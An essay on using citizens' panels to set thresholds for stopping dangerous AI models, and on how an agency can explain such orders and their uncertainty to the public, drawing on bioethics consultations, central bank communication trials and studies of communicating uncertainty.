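Deciding which AI models are too powerful takes more than test results, because somebody has to judge how much danger is worth accepting. An agency can put that question to a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lottery to study a problem for several days and recommend what to do.

### How an assembly works

The organisers start by inviting far more people than they need. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes an assembly of 40 people that the center, a research centre at a Swiss technical university, ran in French-speaking Switzerland. It began recruiting with 7,000 random addresses from the federal statistics office.

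Most people ignore such invitations, and those who accept are not typical, so the organisers hold a second lottery with quotas. Suppose 300 graduates and 100 non-graduates volunteer for a panel of 90 in a hypothetical country where a third of adults are graduates. The panel needs 30 graduates and 60 others, so each graduate has a 10 percent chance of a place and each non-graduate has a 60 percent chance. Even with further quotas for age, sex and region, many different panels would qualify. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) explains that a selection algorithm assigns a probability to each of these panels, and the organisers then draw one using those probabilities. Quotas can't correct for everything, because people who give up three weekends to discuss AI probably care about it more than their neighbours do.

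The members then learn about the subject, discuss it and reach conclusions. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Citizens’ Summit to explore public views on future of the ‘14-day rule’* (2026) describes a British example about how long scientists may keep human embryos in the laboratory. More than 100 people were to spend 25 hours in six sessions over two months. They would learn how embryos develop, what the law allows and what scientists could study instead, and hear from people who disagreed. The organisers also wrote fictional scenes for them to discuss. In one, from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue*, a father and daughter disagree about embryo research and how their Christian faith bears on it.

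Whoever chooses the speakers and writes the briefings can steer a panel. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics therefore had an outside oversight group and independent evaluators. Its *14-day rule for Human Embryo Research Public Dialogue Oversight Group Meeting 5* (2026) records that group members asked whether participants had changed their minds, and why. They also wanted the final report to cover people who favoured a shorter limit or none. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) cites research that found such panels deliberated well, could overcome polarisation and were hard for elites to manipulate through framing.

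A citizens' assembly is best at questions about what to value. In Ireland, 99 citizens and a judge considered the constitutional ban on abortion and recommended ending it, and two thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. An assembly on AI could say how long people should go without a model to avoid a small chance of disaster, and whether hospitals should get more notice than other users. It could not tell whether a test of a model's biological skills is valid, and a majority vote would not make the test valid. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) argues that being committed to public deliberation in general does not settle which AI questions to give an assembly.

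Like a national poll, a panel is also a poor substitute for asking the people a restriction would hurt.

### Embryos, mitochondria and GM crops

Britain's best-known limit on scientific research, the 14-day rule for human embryos, came from a committee whose members were appointed by ministers rather than chosen by lot. The government set up the inquiry into human fertilisation and embryology in July 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock, and its members included doctors and people from many other professions and interests, according to Hansard (1984). It reported two years later. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* describes a public debate in which one camp opposed all embryo research and another wanted it to continue for as long as it was technically possible.

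The committee asked up to what stage destroying an embryo could be justified, a more practical question than when life begins, which it did not try to settle (*The beginning of becoming a human*). It chose 14 days, a limit that a US government report had proposed in 1979. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* notes that both reports drew on public meetings and hundreds of letters. The primitive streak, the first sign of the body's layout, appears at about day 15, and after that the embryo can no longer become twins (*Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*). Warnock also wanted a rule that was easy to enforce, explaining that "Everyone can count up to 14" (quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, 2026).

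People did not accept the 14-day limit on embryo research at once. In 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 to give a second reading to a bill that would have banned the research, but the bill ran out of time. In 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow the research, and Parliament put the limit into law.

One reason the 14-day limit on embryo research lasted is that for decades it barely affected scientists, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for that long. In 2016 two teams came close and stopped their experiments because of the limit. Now that it restricts their research, scientists are pressing to change it. The HFEA, the British embryo regulator, has recommended extending the limit, to 28 days according to the charity Progress Educational Trust. In a 2023 public dialogue, 70 people spent over 15 hours on the subject, and most supported some extension or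 change, with conditions (Babraham Institute, 2023).

The Nuffield Council planned to publish its own findings in autumn 2026, and in early December its website still presented the future of the 14-day rule as an open question. In November the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research, but kept the 14-day limit (Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026)).

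The HFEA itself ran the consultation on mitochondrial donation. Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and carry a few genes of their own, and a mother can pass on faults in these genes that cause severe disease. Doctors can move the parents' main genetic material into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, but British law at the time did not allow them to use such an egg in treatment. In 2012 the HFEA held workshops in three cities, surveyed nearly 1,000 people and ran an open questionnaire that about 1,800 people completed.

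People in the workshops and the survey mostly favoured the technique, but more of those who filled in the open questionnaire opposed it than supported it. The HFEA told ministers in 2013 that there was broad support, and critics accused it of playing down the opposition. It had a good reason to give the questionnaire less weight, since campaigners on either side can send in as many replies as they like. But an agency that uses several methods can also pick the result it prefers. It can avoid being suspected of this by announcing beforehand what each method is for.

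In February 2015 the House of Commons approved mitochondrial donation by 382 votes to 128, and the House of Lords by 280 to 48. In 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight babies born using the technique. The consultation may have helped, but it came before a decision to permit a technology, which requires people to give up much less than a decision to restrict one.

The debate over genetically modified (GM) crops went worse. In 2003 the British government paid for "GM Nation?", six weeks of public discussion under an independent board. People held more than 600 local meetings and returned about 37,000 questionnaires, and more than half of respondents said they did not want GM crops under any circumstances. But anyone could take part, and many who did already had strong views. Academics evaluating the debate surveyed a national sample that summer and found that 36 percent opposed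 GM food, 13 percent supported it and 39 percent did neither.

The organisers had foreseen the problem of self-selection and recruited 77 people for small groups that met twice. These recruits were more undecided at first than the people who had chosen to take part, but the organisers reported that the recruits also grew more doubtful about GM crops as they learned more. Self-selection therefore exaggerated the hostility to GM crops but probably did not create it.

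Ministers had promised to respond to the public debate on GM crops, but had not said how much weight they would give it relative to the two studies they had also ordered, one on the science and one on the costs and benefits. The debate ended before scientists published the results of large field trials. In March 2004 the government refused a general ban and approved one GM maize in principle. Bayer, which owned the maize, abandoned it within weeks and blamed the government's conditions. Opponents got most of what they wanted in practice, but could still say that ministers had ignored them.

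### Will people who were not there accept the result?

Even a large assembly leaves out nearly everyone, so its value to an agency depends on how people outside it view it. In *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?* (2023), Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere reported an online experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium. The experiment compared decisions politicians made alone with decisions they made after advice from a citizens' panel. Political support tended to be higher with a panel than without one if the government adopted all of the panel's recommendations, but lower if it adopted none.

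Asking for advice is therefore risky. Suppose, with invented figures, that following a panel's advice raises an agency's support by 4 points and overruling it lowers support by 6. The agency then gains support on average only if it follows the advice more than 60 percent of the time. An agency that has already made up its mind should not convene a panel.

The experiment is limited because participants read a short description, answered questions straight away, and lost nothing themselves. Esaiasson and colleagues had earlier found that people care most about getting the result they want, which suggests that a panel's approval would do less to make the decision seem legitimate to someone who has just lost a product she depends on.

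The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a more basic objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), arguing that giving such panels the power to decide would require everyone else to defer to them blindly. Other citizens did not choose the members, cannot dismiss them and did not hear the discussion. A lottery can make a panel resemble the public at first, but the sessions are meant to let members change their minds, so by the end they may no longer think like the public.

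If a panel votes 60 to 40 to withdraw the painkiller, the woman who depends on it might well have voted with the 40, and she has no obvious reason to adopt the majority's view. Raz's argument for deferring to the regulator does not give her one, because it depends on the regulator knowing more about heart attacks than she does, and the panel has had only a few weekends to learn about them.

The political theorists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren see a more modest role for panels, as trusted informants. Nobody can study every public question, so people often rely on a friend who has read about the subject and has nothing to gain from the answer. A panel could do the same for strangers, who would still be free to disagree.

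Oregon has used citizen panels to inform voters before referendums. In 2010 a panel of 24 voters spent several days on a proposal for longer sentences for some repeat offenders, and 21 of them opposed it. The state printed both sides' reasons in the pamphlet it sends to voters. In an experiment by John Gastil and colleagues, people who read the panel's statement were much less likely to support the proposal than people who did not. The proposal still passed with about 57 percent of the vote, since some voters never read the statement and others were free to reject it. Lafont wants to protect that freedom, and she does not object to panels that inform a public debate rather than end it. An agency that takes her objection seriously would publish a panel's arguments on both sides as well as its vote, and leave the decision to a body that voters can remove.

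### Public deliberation on AI

Governments consulting the public on AI have mostly used open consultations, which have the same weakness as the GM Nation? debate. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares consultations in the United States, Colombia and Australia. In each country fewer than 1 percent of people took part, and officials did little with what they heard.

Several public bodies and universities have tried selecting participants at random instead. In an early example in 2024, 60 randomly selected people met in Brussels to discuss Europe's future with AI, a few weeks before the European Parliament's final debate on the AI Act (Democracy Technologies (2024)). A Swiss assembly of 40 members made 20 proposals centred on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. Its organisers had also surveyed 734 residents.

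Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* describes how Snohomish County, in the US state of Washington, asked 29 residents in spring 2026 how its own offices should use AI. They worked for about 40 hours over three weekends. The question was narrower than most, but the county could act on the answer. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that about 150 people from all 27 EU countries discussed AI along with media literacy, inequality and crisis preparedness, and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations. With so many subjects in three sessions, they can't have spent long on AI.

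Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), published public views on AI in healthcare in June. Its sources included public deliberative sessions and an open call for evidence that drew 760 replies. People wanted safety checks, human oversight and monitoring of products already in use, but they also wanted patients to benefit quickly. The regulator's announcement combines the themes from all its sources, so readers can't tell which views people held after deliberating and which came from people who chose to write in.

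People readily agree on transparency and human oversight when they don't have to give anything up for them. The proposals and themes that these organisers highlight do not cover how likely a disaster should be before officials withdraw a model, or how long people should go without it. An agency that wants the public's help with a stop order will have to ask about both.

Some proposals would give the public a more regular role. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for a standing assembly in Britain. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a new AI law, with public consultation before the details of its prohibitions are set, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. An open consultation on bans would attract companies and campaigners, so the government should also consult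 a randomly chosen panel.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after three months of briefings. They would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out the values an AI model should follow, and companies would have to adopt one to win federal contracts. CAISI would test how models behaved under each constitution but would not choose between them. This division of labour is sensible, although CAISI would have some influence over the choice because it would also help prepare the briefings.

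### Setting a threshold before the emergency

A panel is far too slow for an emergency. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics held its summit over two months and expected the whole project to take 18 months. In the earlier invented example, a real fault in a model caused an average loss of $50 million a day, so waiting 60 days for a panel would cost $3 billion.

But the agency can ask its questions earlier, when it sets the published threshold for a stop. MacKenzie and Warren suggest using panels this way on new issues, before most people have formed an opinion. The work divides roughly as follows.

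| Question | Who is best placed to answer |
|---|---|
| Does the test measure the dangerous ability? | Testers and outside specialists |
| How likely is a disaster of a given size? | Specialists, with their disagreements on record |
| How likely must it be before people should lose the model? | A citizens' panel, advising the legislature |
| What would a sudden stop break? | Hospitals, firms and others who use the model |
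| Who should bear the cost? | The legislature, after hearing the panel and the losers |

A panel could help decide how likely a disaster must be to justify a delay. In the example of the twenty delays, delaying broke even at a 1 percent chance of disaster. A panel might still want to delay at 0.5 percent, where a delay costs twice what it saves on average, because members think deaths matter more than lost sales. Members who rely on the product might prefer a threshold of 2 percent.

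The legislature would then adopt a number, or reject the panel's advice and say why, before anyone knew which company the decision would affect. People would still argue about whether a particular model had exceeded the published number, because a 0.5 percent chance of disaster can't be counted the way 14 days can. Lawmakers would have to tie the number to test results that outsiders can reproduce, and specialists would have to keep checking that the tests still measured the danger.

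A standing panel that had already studied the subject could also meet within days of an emergency order. It would be too late to influence the order, but it could advise on whether to renew it.

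## Explaining the decision to people who will not read the report

Most people who lose access to an AI model because of a stop order will never have heard of the threshold behind the order, even if a citizens' panel debated it and lawmakers adopted it. They will learn about the order from a headline or an error message. Central banks face a similar difficulty when they raise interest rates, and economists have run large randomised trials on how to explain such decisions.

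Alan Blinder, the former Federal Reserve vice chair, predicted in 2018 that central banks would keep trying to communicate with ordinary people and would mostly fail. In their review *Central Bank Communication with the General Public* (2022; journal version 2024), Blinder, Ehrmann and colleagues judged that the prediction had been more right than wrong so far. They examine understanding, expectations and trust separately because a message can improve one without changing the others.

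### Getting through to people who are not listening

Bond traders study every word from a central bank because a change of phrasing can cost them money, but households have much less to gain and can reasonably ignore most of it. When policy succeeds, they follow it even less. Blinder and colleagues report that the share of British households with "no idea" what inflation would be in a year rose from around 10 percent in the early 2000s to nearly 20 percent by 2019, after a long period of low inflation. Google searches for "inflation" then jumped when prices did in late 2021. An agency that prevents rare disasters should likewise expect hardly anyone to know what it does until it blocks something, when millions may suddenly want to know.

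Most people do not hear about even major announcements. In 2020 the Federal Reserve said that it would aim for 2 percent inflation on average, so that inflation could run higher for a while after a low period. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and colleagues, in *Average Inflation Targeting and Household Expectations*, surveyed American households daily and found that the share who had heard any news about monetary policy, a minority, rose very slightly and fell back within days. Those who had heard the news were no better than others at identifying the new strategy.

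Trials don't show how few people would normally read a notice, because everyone in the treatment group gets the message. Suppose a better notice raises the share of readers who understand an order from 30 to 60 percent. If only one person in ten reads the notice and nobody else understands the order, the share of the public who understand it rises from 3 to 6 percent. Getting twice as many people to read the old notice would have the same effect.

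### A figure, an official statement and a news story

*Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber, 2022) reports a survey of nearly 20,000 Americans in May and June 2018. Fewer than one in five knew that the Fed's inflation target was 2 percent, and almost 40 percent thought it was 10 percent or more. The researchers asked people what inflation they expected over the next year, gave eight randomly chosen groups different things to read, and asked again. A ninth group read nothing. Everyone received the same follow-up questions three and six months later.

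The table shows how much each text changed expected inflation, in percentage points, compared with the group that read nothing.

| What people read | At once | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Fed's target of 2% | −1.0 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| The Fed's forecast of 1.9% | −1.1 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Inflation over the past year | −1.0 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| The Fed's full statement | −1.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
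| A *USA Today* story on the same Fed meeting | −0.4 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| The latest unemployment rate | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| The recent rise in petrol prices | +1.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| US population growth of 2% in three years | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

Reading a single figure lowered people's inflation expectations about as much as reading the whole dense official statement. Some of that effect may come from people repeating the number they had just read. Population growth has little to do with inflation, but reading that it was 2 percent still lowered people's inflation forecasts by 0.2 percentage points, about a fifth of the effect of reading the actual inflation target.

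The effects had mostly faded after three months and were gone after six, largely because people forgot what they had read. An agency that explains a stop order only once should expect the same, so it needs to repeat the explanation whenever it renews the order.

The petrol figure raised expectations by more than the Fed's statement lowered them. People know petrol prices from their own lives. A stop order will also have effects that people experience directly, such as a hospital being unable to book appointments, and an agency's two-sentence explanation will have to compete with those experiences.

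The news story had less than half the effect of the official statement. Coibion and colleagues think people discounted it because it came from a newspaper. Asked separately, respondents rated newspapers as less credible than friends or social media. People with less education or lower incomes discounted the story more than others, but reacted to the official statement much like everyone else.

But the texts also differed in content. The June story opened with the news that inflation was "creeping higher", and it lowered expectations by 0.3 points, compared with 0.6 for the calmer May story. That gap could be chance, but the wording may explain part of the weak result. Even the May story had only about half the effect of the official statement that people read that month.

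### Plain words and familiar things

In November 2017 the Bank of England began publishing its quarterly Inflation Report in three layers. The top layer gave the interest rate decision with a few icons that people could share on social media. The second was a Visual Summary in plain English with charts, and the third was the full report, which had its own technical summary.

*Central Bank Communications and the General Public* (Haldane and McMahon, 2018) tested the Bank of England's new Visual Summary on 285 members of the public and a group of first-year graduate economics students at Oxford. *Enhancing central bank communications with behavioural insights* (Bholat, Broughton and colleagues, 2018) describes the results. Both groups found the Visual Summary easier to understand than the technical summary. It brought the public's view of the economy closer to the Bank's but did not improve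 their opinion of the Bank. It improved the students' opinion of the Bank but did not change their view of the economy.

Bholat and colleagues then ran a larger trial with 2,275 people, chosen to resemble the British population. Each person read one of four summaries and answered five questions about it. The researchers had written two of the summaries. One was a half-length version of the Visual Summary. The other, the Relatable Summary, addressed the reader as "you", replaced "inflation" with "rising prices" and explained what a weaker pound does to the cost of a holiday abroad.

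| Summary | Words | US school grade needed to read it | Correct answers out of 5 | People who finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 879 | 15 | 2.0 | 78% |
| Visual | 1,069 | 7 | 2.5 | 79% |
| Visual, shortened | 535 | 6 | 2.6 | 82% |
| Relatable | 407 | 5 | 2.9 | 86% |

About one in eight readers of the technical summary answered at least four questions correctly, compared with one in three readers of the Relatable Summary. More people gave up on the technical version, and if they were the ones who found it hardest, the true difference is larger. The researchers paid people for correct answers, which no agency will do, and readers of the best summary still got about two questions in five wrong.

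The researchers asked how much someone who spends 100 pounds a week on groceries should budget for next year. Among readers of the technical summary, 27 percent answered correctly, compared with 58 percent of those who read the Relatable Summary. This is one of the most striking results, but it needs some caution because the Relatable Summary had explained 2 percent inflation with a 100-pound basket of goods, which nearly gave readers the answer. On a similar question about pay, the gap was smaller, at 25 percent compared with 40 percent.

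The Relatable Summary changed several things at once. *Enhancing central bank communications using simple and relatable information* (Bholat, Broughton and colleagues, 2019) added experiments to separate their effects. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that ran the trials with the Bank, reports that charts and icons made no significant difference. Simpler language raised comprehension scores by about 15 percent at the same length and without pictures. Relating the content to daily life raised them by 19 percent compared with a text of equal length and difficulty.

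A text with too many difficult ideas is hard to understand even when its words are simple. McMahon and Naylor (2023) gave people invented central bank reports that varied in the difficulty of their language and of their concepts. Difficult concepts had a larger negative effect than difficult language. They reduced how much people understood, how much they thought they understood and how warmly they felt about the central bank, even among people who had studied economics at university. A drafter therefore has to replace terms like "cyber-offensive uplift" with "help with hacking", but also has the harder task of deciding which ideas to leave for the next layer.

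### Rate rises, bond purchases and bad news

People also draw conclusions from the decision itself, and these can be the opposite of what the agency intended. Central banks raise interest rates to reduce inflation, but American households tend to think that a higher rate will increase it. The researchers who found this, cited by Blinder and colleagues, suggest that people expect bad things to go together.

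Edward Knotek and colleagues tested explanations of the Fed's recent rate rises in *The Effects of Interest Rate Increases on Consumers' Inflation Expectations* (2024). They found only weak evidence that telling people about the rises lowered expected inflation on average. The effect was much stronger among people who had not already heard the news and who took enough time to read the message.

Quantitative easing can also backfire. The ECB bought bonds during the pandemic to support the economy, but people who learned of the programme in a survey lowered their forecasts of economic growth. Blinder and colleagues think these people may have taken the purchases as a sign that the economy was weaker than they had thought. In an American trial, people who learned that the Fed had cut rates because of the pandemic lowered their inflation forecasts, although a rate cut should, if anything, raise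 them. The effect largely disappeared among people who also read that the disease was less severe than they had believed.

An order to stop an AI model could alarm people in the same way. Someone who reads that a model can help criminals rob banks may conclude that a robbery has happened, or that every AI model is dangerous. The pandemic trial suggests that an agency can prevent some of this by saying what its order does not mean.

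### Trust is harder to move

Readers of the Relatable Summary rated its information as slightly more trustworthy on a scale from 0 to 10. Neither version of the Visual Summary had a significant effect. The Relatable Summary also improved people's opinion of the Bank the most, according to the Behavioural Insights Team. But Istrefi (2019), commenting on the study, pointed out that questioning the same people before and after they read a summary would have tested its effect better. Blinder and colleagues report that a Dutch study did this for the ECB and found that explaining how the ECB tries to keep prices stable had no effect on trust.

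Their review also cites several surveys in which people who knew more about their central bank trusted it more. That fits the knowledge-deficit model, but people may instead learn more about institutions they already trust. Another study found that openness improved trust in the ECB only up to a point. In an ECB survey, people reported less trust when the trust question came late, after they had time to think about the institution.

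A well-written notice will probably do more to help people understand an order than to make them trust the agency. Understanding is still useful because it lets them look for a replacement or prepare an appeal.

### Who says it, and where

Few people would hear from an agency that bypassed journalists, though the trial with the *USA Today* story might seem a reason to do so. In a 2021 survey, people in the euro area had heard of the ECB mainly through television and printed newspapers, and few had used its website. On the Bank of England's website, the technical summary got 40 percent more page views than the plain one in February 2018, which suggests that many visitors were already specialists.

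Agencies can influence what journalists write, however. One study in the review by Blinder and colleagues found that media coverage of a central bank depended more on how the bank drafted its announcements than on the state of the economy. If the first two sentences of a notice are short and complete, reporters can copy them. Press conferences also help. News about the Fed reached more Americans on days when it announced a decision, but only if it also held a press conference. The Bank of Jamaica has gone further by making music videos and comparing stable inflation to the bassline in reggae.

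Who speaks can matter too. In one experiment, women who received information from a female Fed official were more likely to look for more information about the Fed afterwards. That is a reason to have several spokespeople, but Blinder has warned that a central bank with too many voices has "no voice at all", so an agency could have different people deliver the same two sentences.

An AI agency could use a channel that central banks lack by requiring the developer to display the notice on the screen where the model used to be. Anyone who tried to use the model would then see the reason immediately. Patients of a hospital that uses the model for bookings would still not see the notice, so the hospital needs a version to give them.

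### When a simple message promises too much

A short message has little room for conditions, and people may later remember it as a guarantee. Haldane, Macaulay and McMahon examine this risk in *The 3 E's of Central Bank Communication with the Public*, using a model in which trust and engagement start low. They conclude that reaching more people, despite its benefits, can leave society worse off unless the central bank also explains, engages and educates. Simple forecasts are especially risky because people will be disappointed when they fail, as the Cumbrian farmers were by the three-week forecast for the sheep ban.

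A bold promise can also succeed. In July 2012, when investors feared that the euro might break up, the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, said that it would do "whatever it takes to preserve the euro". Markets calmed immediately, and the ECB never had to use the bond-buying programme it announced. But Draghi was mainly promising what the ECB would do, and it had the means to do it. An agency can likewise promise to decide by 14 March whether to lift an order, but it should not promise that the model will be back by then, because that depends on whether the engineers can fix it.

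Announcements about future interest rates also have less effect when they leave the timing unclear. In *Forward Guidance and Household Expectations*, Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues gave more than 25,000 Americans 22 kinds of information about inflation and interest rates. Information about rates for the current and next year strongly affected people's expectations, while information about later years added little. A date a few weeks away is probably worth putting in the first two sentences of the announcement, while a three-year plan can go in the technical file.

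### Explanation or propaganda?

Some people will object that an agency should not use public money and behavioural science to win support for its own orders. The techniques in these trials would make a mistaken order as readable as a sound one, and if a friendlier style raises trust, it also raises trust in careless agencies.

American law reflects this objection, as Congress regularly bars federal agencies from spending money on unauthorised "publicity or propaganda". In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had broken this rule while promoting a regulation to protect streams and wetlands. The EPA had written a supportive message that volunteers posted from their own social media accounts, so their followers could not tell that it came from the agency. The auditors did not count a more ordinary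 campaign that the EPA ran under its own name as covert propaganda.

Central banks openly try to change what people believe, because lower expected inflation helps keep inflation low. An AI agency has less justification for doing this, because its order takes effect when the developer switches off the servers, whether or not the public agrees. The main exception is a model that people have already downloaded to their own computers, because the agency then needs them to choose to stop using it.

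Blinder and colleagues suggest that building trust may be the most important aim of talking to the public. That aim is risky for an agency that restricts technologies, because it leads the agency to favor whichever draft makes it look best. The agency should instead choose the draft that people understand best, and test whether they understand the company's objections as well as the official reasons. If people turn against the order after reading a clear notice, the agency can learn from their reaction about the order itself.

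### A hypothetical notice suspending an AI model

A fictional agency has found that Osprey 3, a model made by a fictional company called Larkfield, can break into banks. All the details are invented. The top layer of the notice, for screens and headlines, has two sentences:

> We have ordered Larkfield to switch off its AI model Osprey 3 because our tests show that it can help criminals break into banks. You can use Osprey 2 in the meantime, and the order will end on 14 March unless we publish new reasons for keeping it.

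The middle layer is a page of reasons:

> On 12 February our testers asked Osprey 3 to break into a copy of a bank's payment system. It succeeded in 40 of 200 attempts, while Osprey 2 succeeded in 2. The law requires us to act when a model succeeds in more than 20. We first asked Larkfield to block this ability. It did, but our testers got around the block within six hours. We also considered letting only customers with a confirmed identity use Osprey 3, but Larkfield cannot yet check identities reliably. About two million people use Osprey 3. Some small firms will lose income, and programmers will lose a good tool for finding faults in their own software. Hospitals that use it to book appointments may keep it until 1 March, on accounts that Larkfield monitors. Larkfield disagrees with us. It says that real banks have alarms that our copy lacked. We do not know how much difference the alarms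 would make, and we are testing this now. We know of no theft in which anyone used Osprey 3. This order does not mean that your bank is under attack, and it does not cover other AI models. Larkfield can appeal to a court today. If your work depends on Osprey 3 and you cannot switch, you can tell us, and we will reply within two days.

The technical file would contain the test method, the results of all 400 attempts, the testers' names and disagreements, Larkfield's full reply and the estimate of what the order costs. It would leave out the steps a thief could copy. The figures have to match in all three layers, since the company's lawyers will compare them.

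It would be shorter for the top layer to say that Osprey 3 is off "until 14 March", but most readers would take that as a promise that the model will return that day.

The table separates the features that researchers have tested in monetary policy from those that are guesses. Even the tested features might work differently for AI.

| Feature of the notice | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Short words and sentences | Comprehension scores about 15% higher at equal length | Tested |
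| "You can use Osprey 2" | Scores 19% higher when the text related to daily life | Tested, though for other content |
| Few ideas in the top layer | Difficult concepts did more harm than difficult language, as McMahon and Naylor found | Tested |
| Reasons as well as the decision | The ECB's new target affected beliefs more when an explanation came with it, according to Blinder and colleagues | Tested |
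| What the order does not mean | One pandemic trial, on inflation forecasts | Partly tested |
| A definite date | Vague timing weakened announcements about interest rates | Partly tested |
| Three layers | Trials of single layers, but not of whether readers move from one to the next | Partly tested |
| Same notice on the model's screen | None | Guess |
| The company's objection | None | Guess |
| An offer to reply within two days | None | Guess |

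These trials measured what readers understood, expected or thought of a central bank. None of the readers was asked to accept a loss of their own, so the trials can't show whether a clear notice makes people more willing to accept losing a tool they need. Esaiasson and colleagues' experiments on procedures suggest that any such effect would be small.

An agency can test whether people understand its notices before it has to stop anything. It could write notices for two or three imaginary cases, show different drafts to random groups of about 500 people each, and ask them when the order ends, what the company says and whether anyone has robbed a bank. It should recruit some of the groups from people who use AI models at work.

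## Saying what is uncertain and what must stay secret

The invented notice about Osprey 3 contains the sentence "We do not know how much difference the alarms would make." Several large experiments since 2020 have found that people usually don't stop trusting experts who admit doubt, though a lot depends on how officials express it. An official who wants support for the order may still be tempted to delete the sentence for fear of losing the public's trust.

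### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people in total, that added uncertainty to short texts about official figures. One text put the number of unemployed people in Britain at 1,484,000. Some readers saw only that figure, some also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Across the four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced it. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the people by 0.21.

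It is sensible to trust a number a little less after learning that it is imprecise. The researchers suspect that giving a range protects the source because admitting uncertainty precisely looks less like incompetence. In an experiment on migration figures, people who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but they reacted to the range as everyone else did.

Halving or doubling the width of the range barely changed how uncertain people thought the number was, so they may notice a margin of error without grasping its size. Writing "an estimated 116,000" did not make readers see any uncertainty. An agency that hedges only with the word "estimated" may therefore protect itself from criticism without showing readers that the number is uncertain.

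Van der Bles and her colleagues also ran a trial on the live BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9 percent made the figure seem less certain but did not significantly reduce trust in it or in the statisticians. These readers already thought highly of the statisticians, and an AI agency cannot count on the same goodwill.

Results during the pandemic were similar. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17 percent of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34 percent slightly lowered trust in the figure but not in its source, while a vague statement of uncertainty lowered trust in both. A second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, found that a range had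 a similarly small effect on trust in forecasts, which are closer to what an agency says about a disaster that has not happened.

The Osprey notice could therefore give a range for its main result. For 40 successes in 200 attempts, the usual statistical formula gives a true rate between about 15 and 26 percent, entirely above the legal limit of 10 percent. But that range accounts only for chance variation in the 200 attempts. Nobody can yet calculate the effect of the alarms, and an invented range would be worse than a vague admission of uncertainty. The agency has to accept the small loss of trust from that admission, or say when it will have the result.

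### Acceptance now or trust later

Admitting a drawback is riskier than admitting a margin of error. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which people read different descriptions of an imaginary vaccine. More than 13,000 people took part, half Danish and half American, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Some descriptions said openly that the vaccine was less safe or less effective than a flu vaccine, while others vaguely called it "sufficiently effective" or its side effects "acceptable".

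In experiments, openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to have it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. So an official who hides a drawback may lose trust without gaining any compliance. A survey of 763 vaccine-hesitant people, *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, is consistent with this. Almost 35 percent said communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about six in ten of those felt important information was missing. People are not always good at explaining their own doubts, though, so the experiments are better evidence.

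Candour about uncertainty should help when bad news arrives. Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns tested this on 2,165 people in Britain in December 2020 (*Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*). Participants read an estimate of how safe or how effective an imaginary vaccine was, with or without a range. The range did not make them less willing to have the vaccine. They then read that the real figure was at the bad end of the range. After this news about effectiveness, people who had seen the range were more willing to have the vaccine than those who had seen a single figure. The difference was similar for safety but could have been due to chance.

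Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, found a similar pattern for trust among 328 British adults. An imaginary official told one group that a vaccine was 60 percent effective and the other that it was between 50 and 70 percent effective. Both groups trusted the official equally at first. After they read that the true figure was nearer 40 percent, below even the range, trust fell further in the group that had heard the single figure, ending 0.34 standard deviations lower than in the other group. The range may not explain the whole difference, because the message containing it also explained why the data were imprecise and said "hopefully" where the other made a promise.

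Candor about weak evidence matters more when an agency has more decisions ahead of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that people have downloaded a dangerous model and an agency needs them to delete it. If the agency hides the weaknesses in its evidence, it persuades 66 percent of them, and if it admits the weaknesses, it persuades 62 percent. If facts later contradict the notice, compliance with the agency's next order falls by 10 points if it hid the weaknesses and by 3 if it admitted them. Hiding them therefore gains 4 points now but risks 7 later, so it raises compliance overall only if the chance of contradiction is below 57 percent, or below 19 percent if the damage lasts for three orders. A minister four months from an election might still take that risk, but an agency that expects to issue orders for decades should not.

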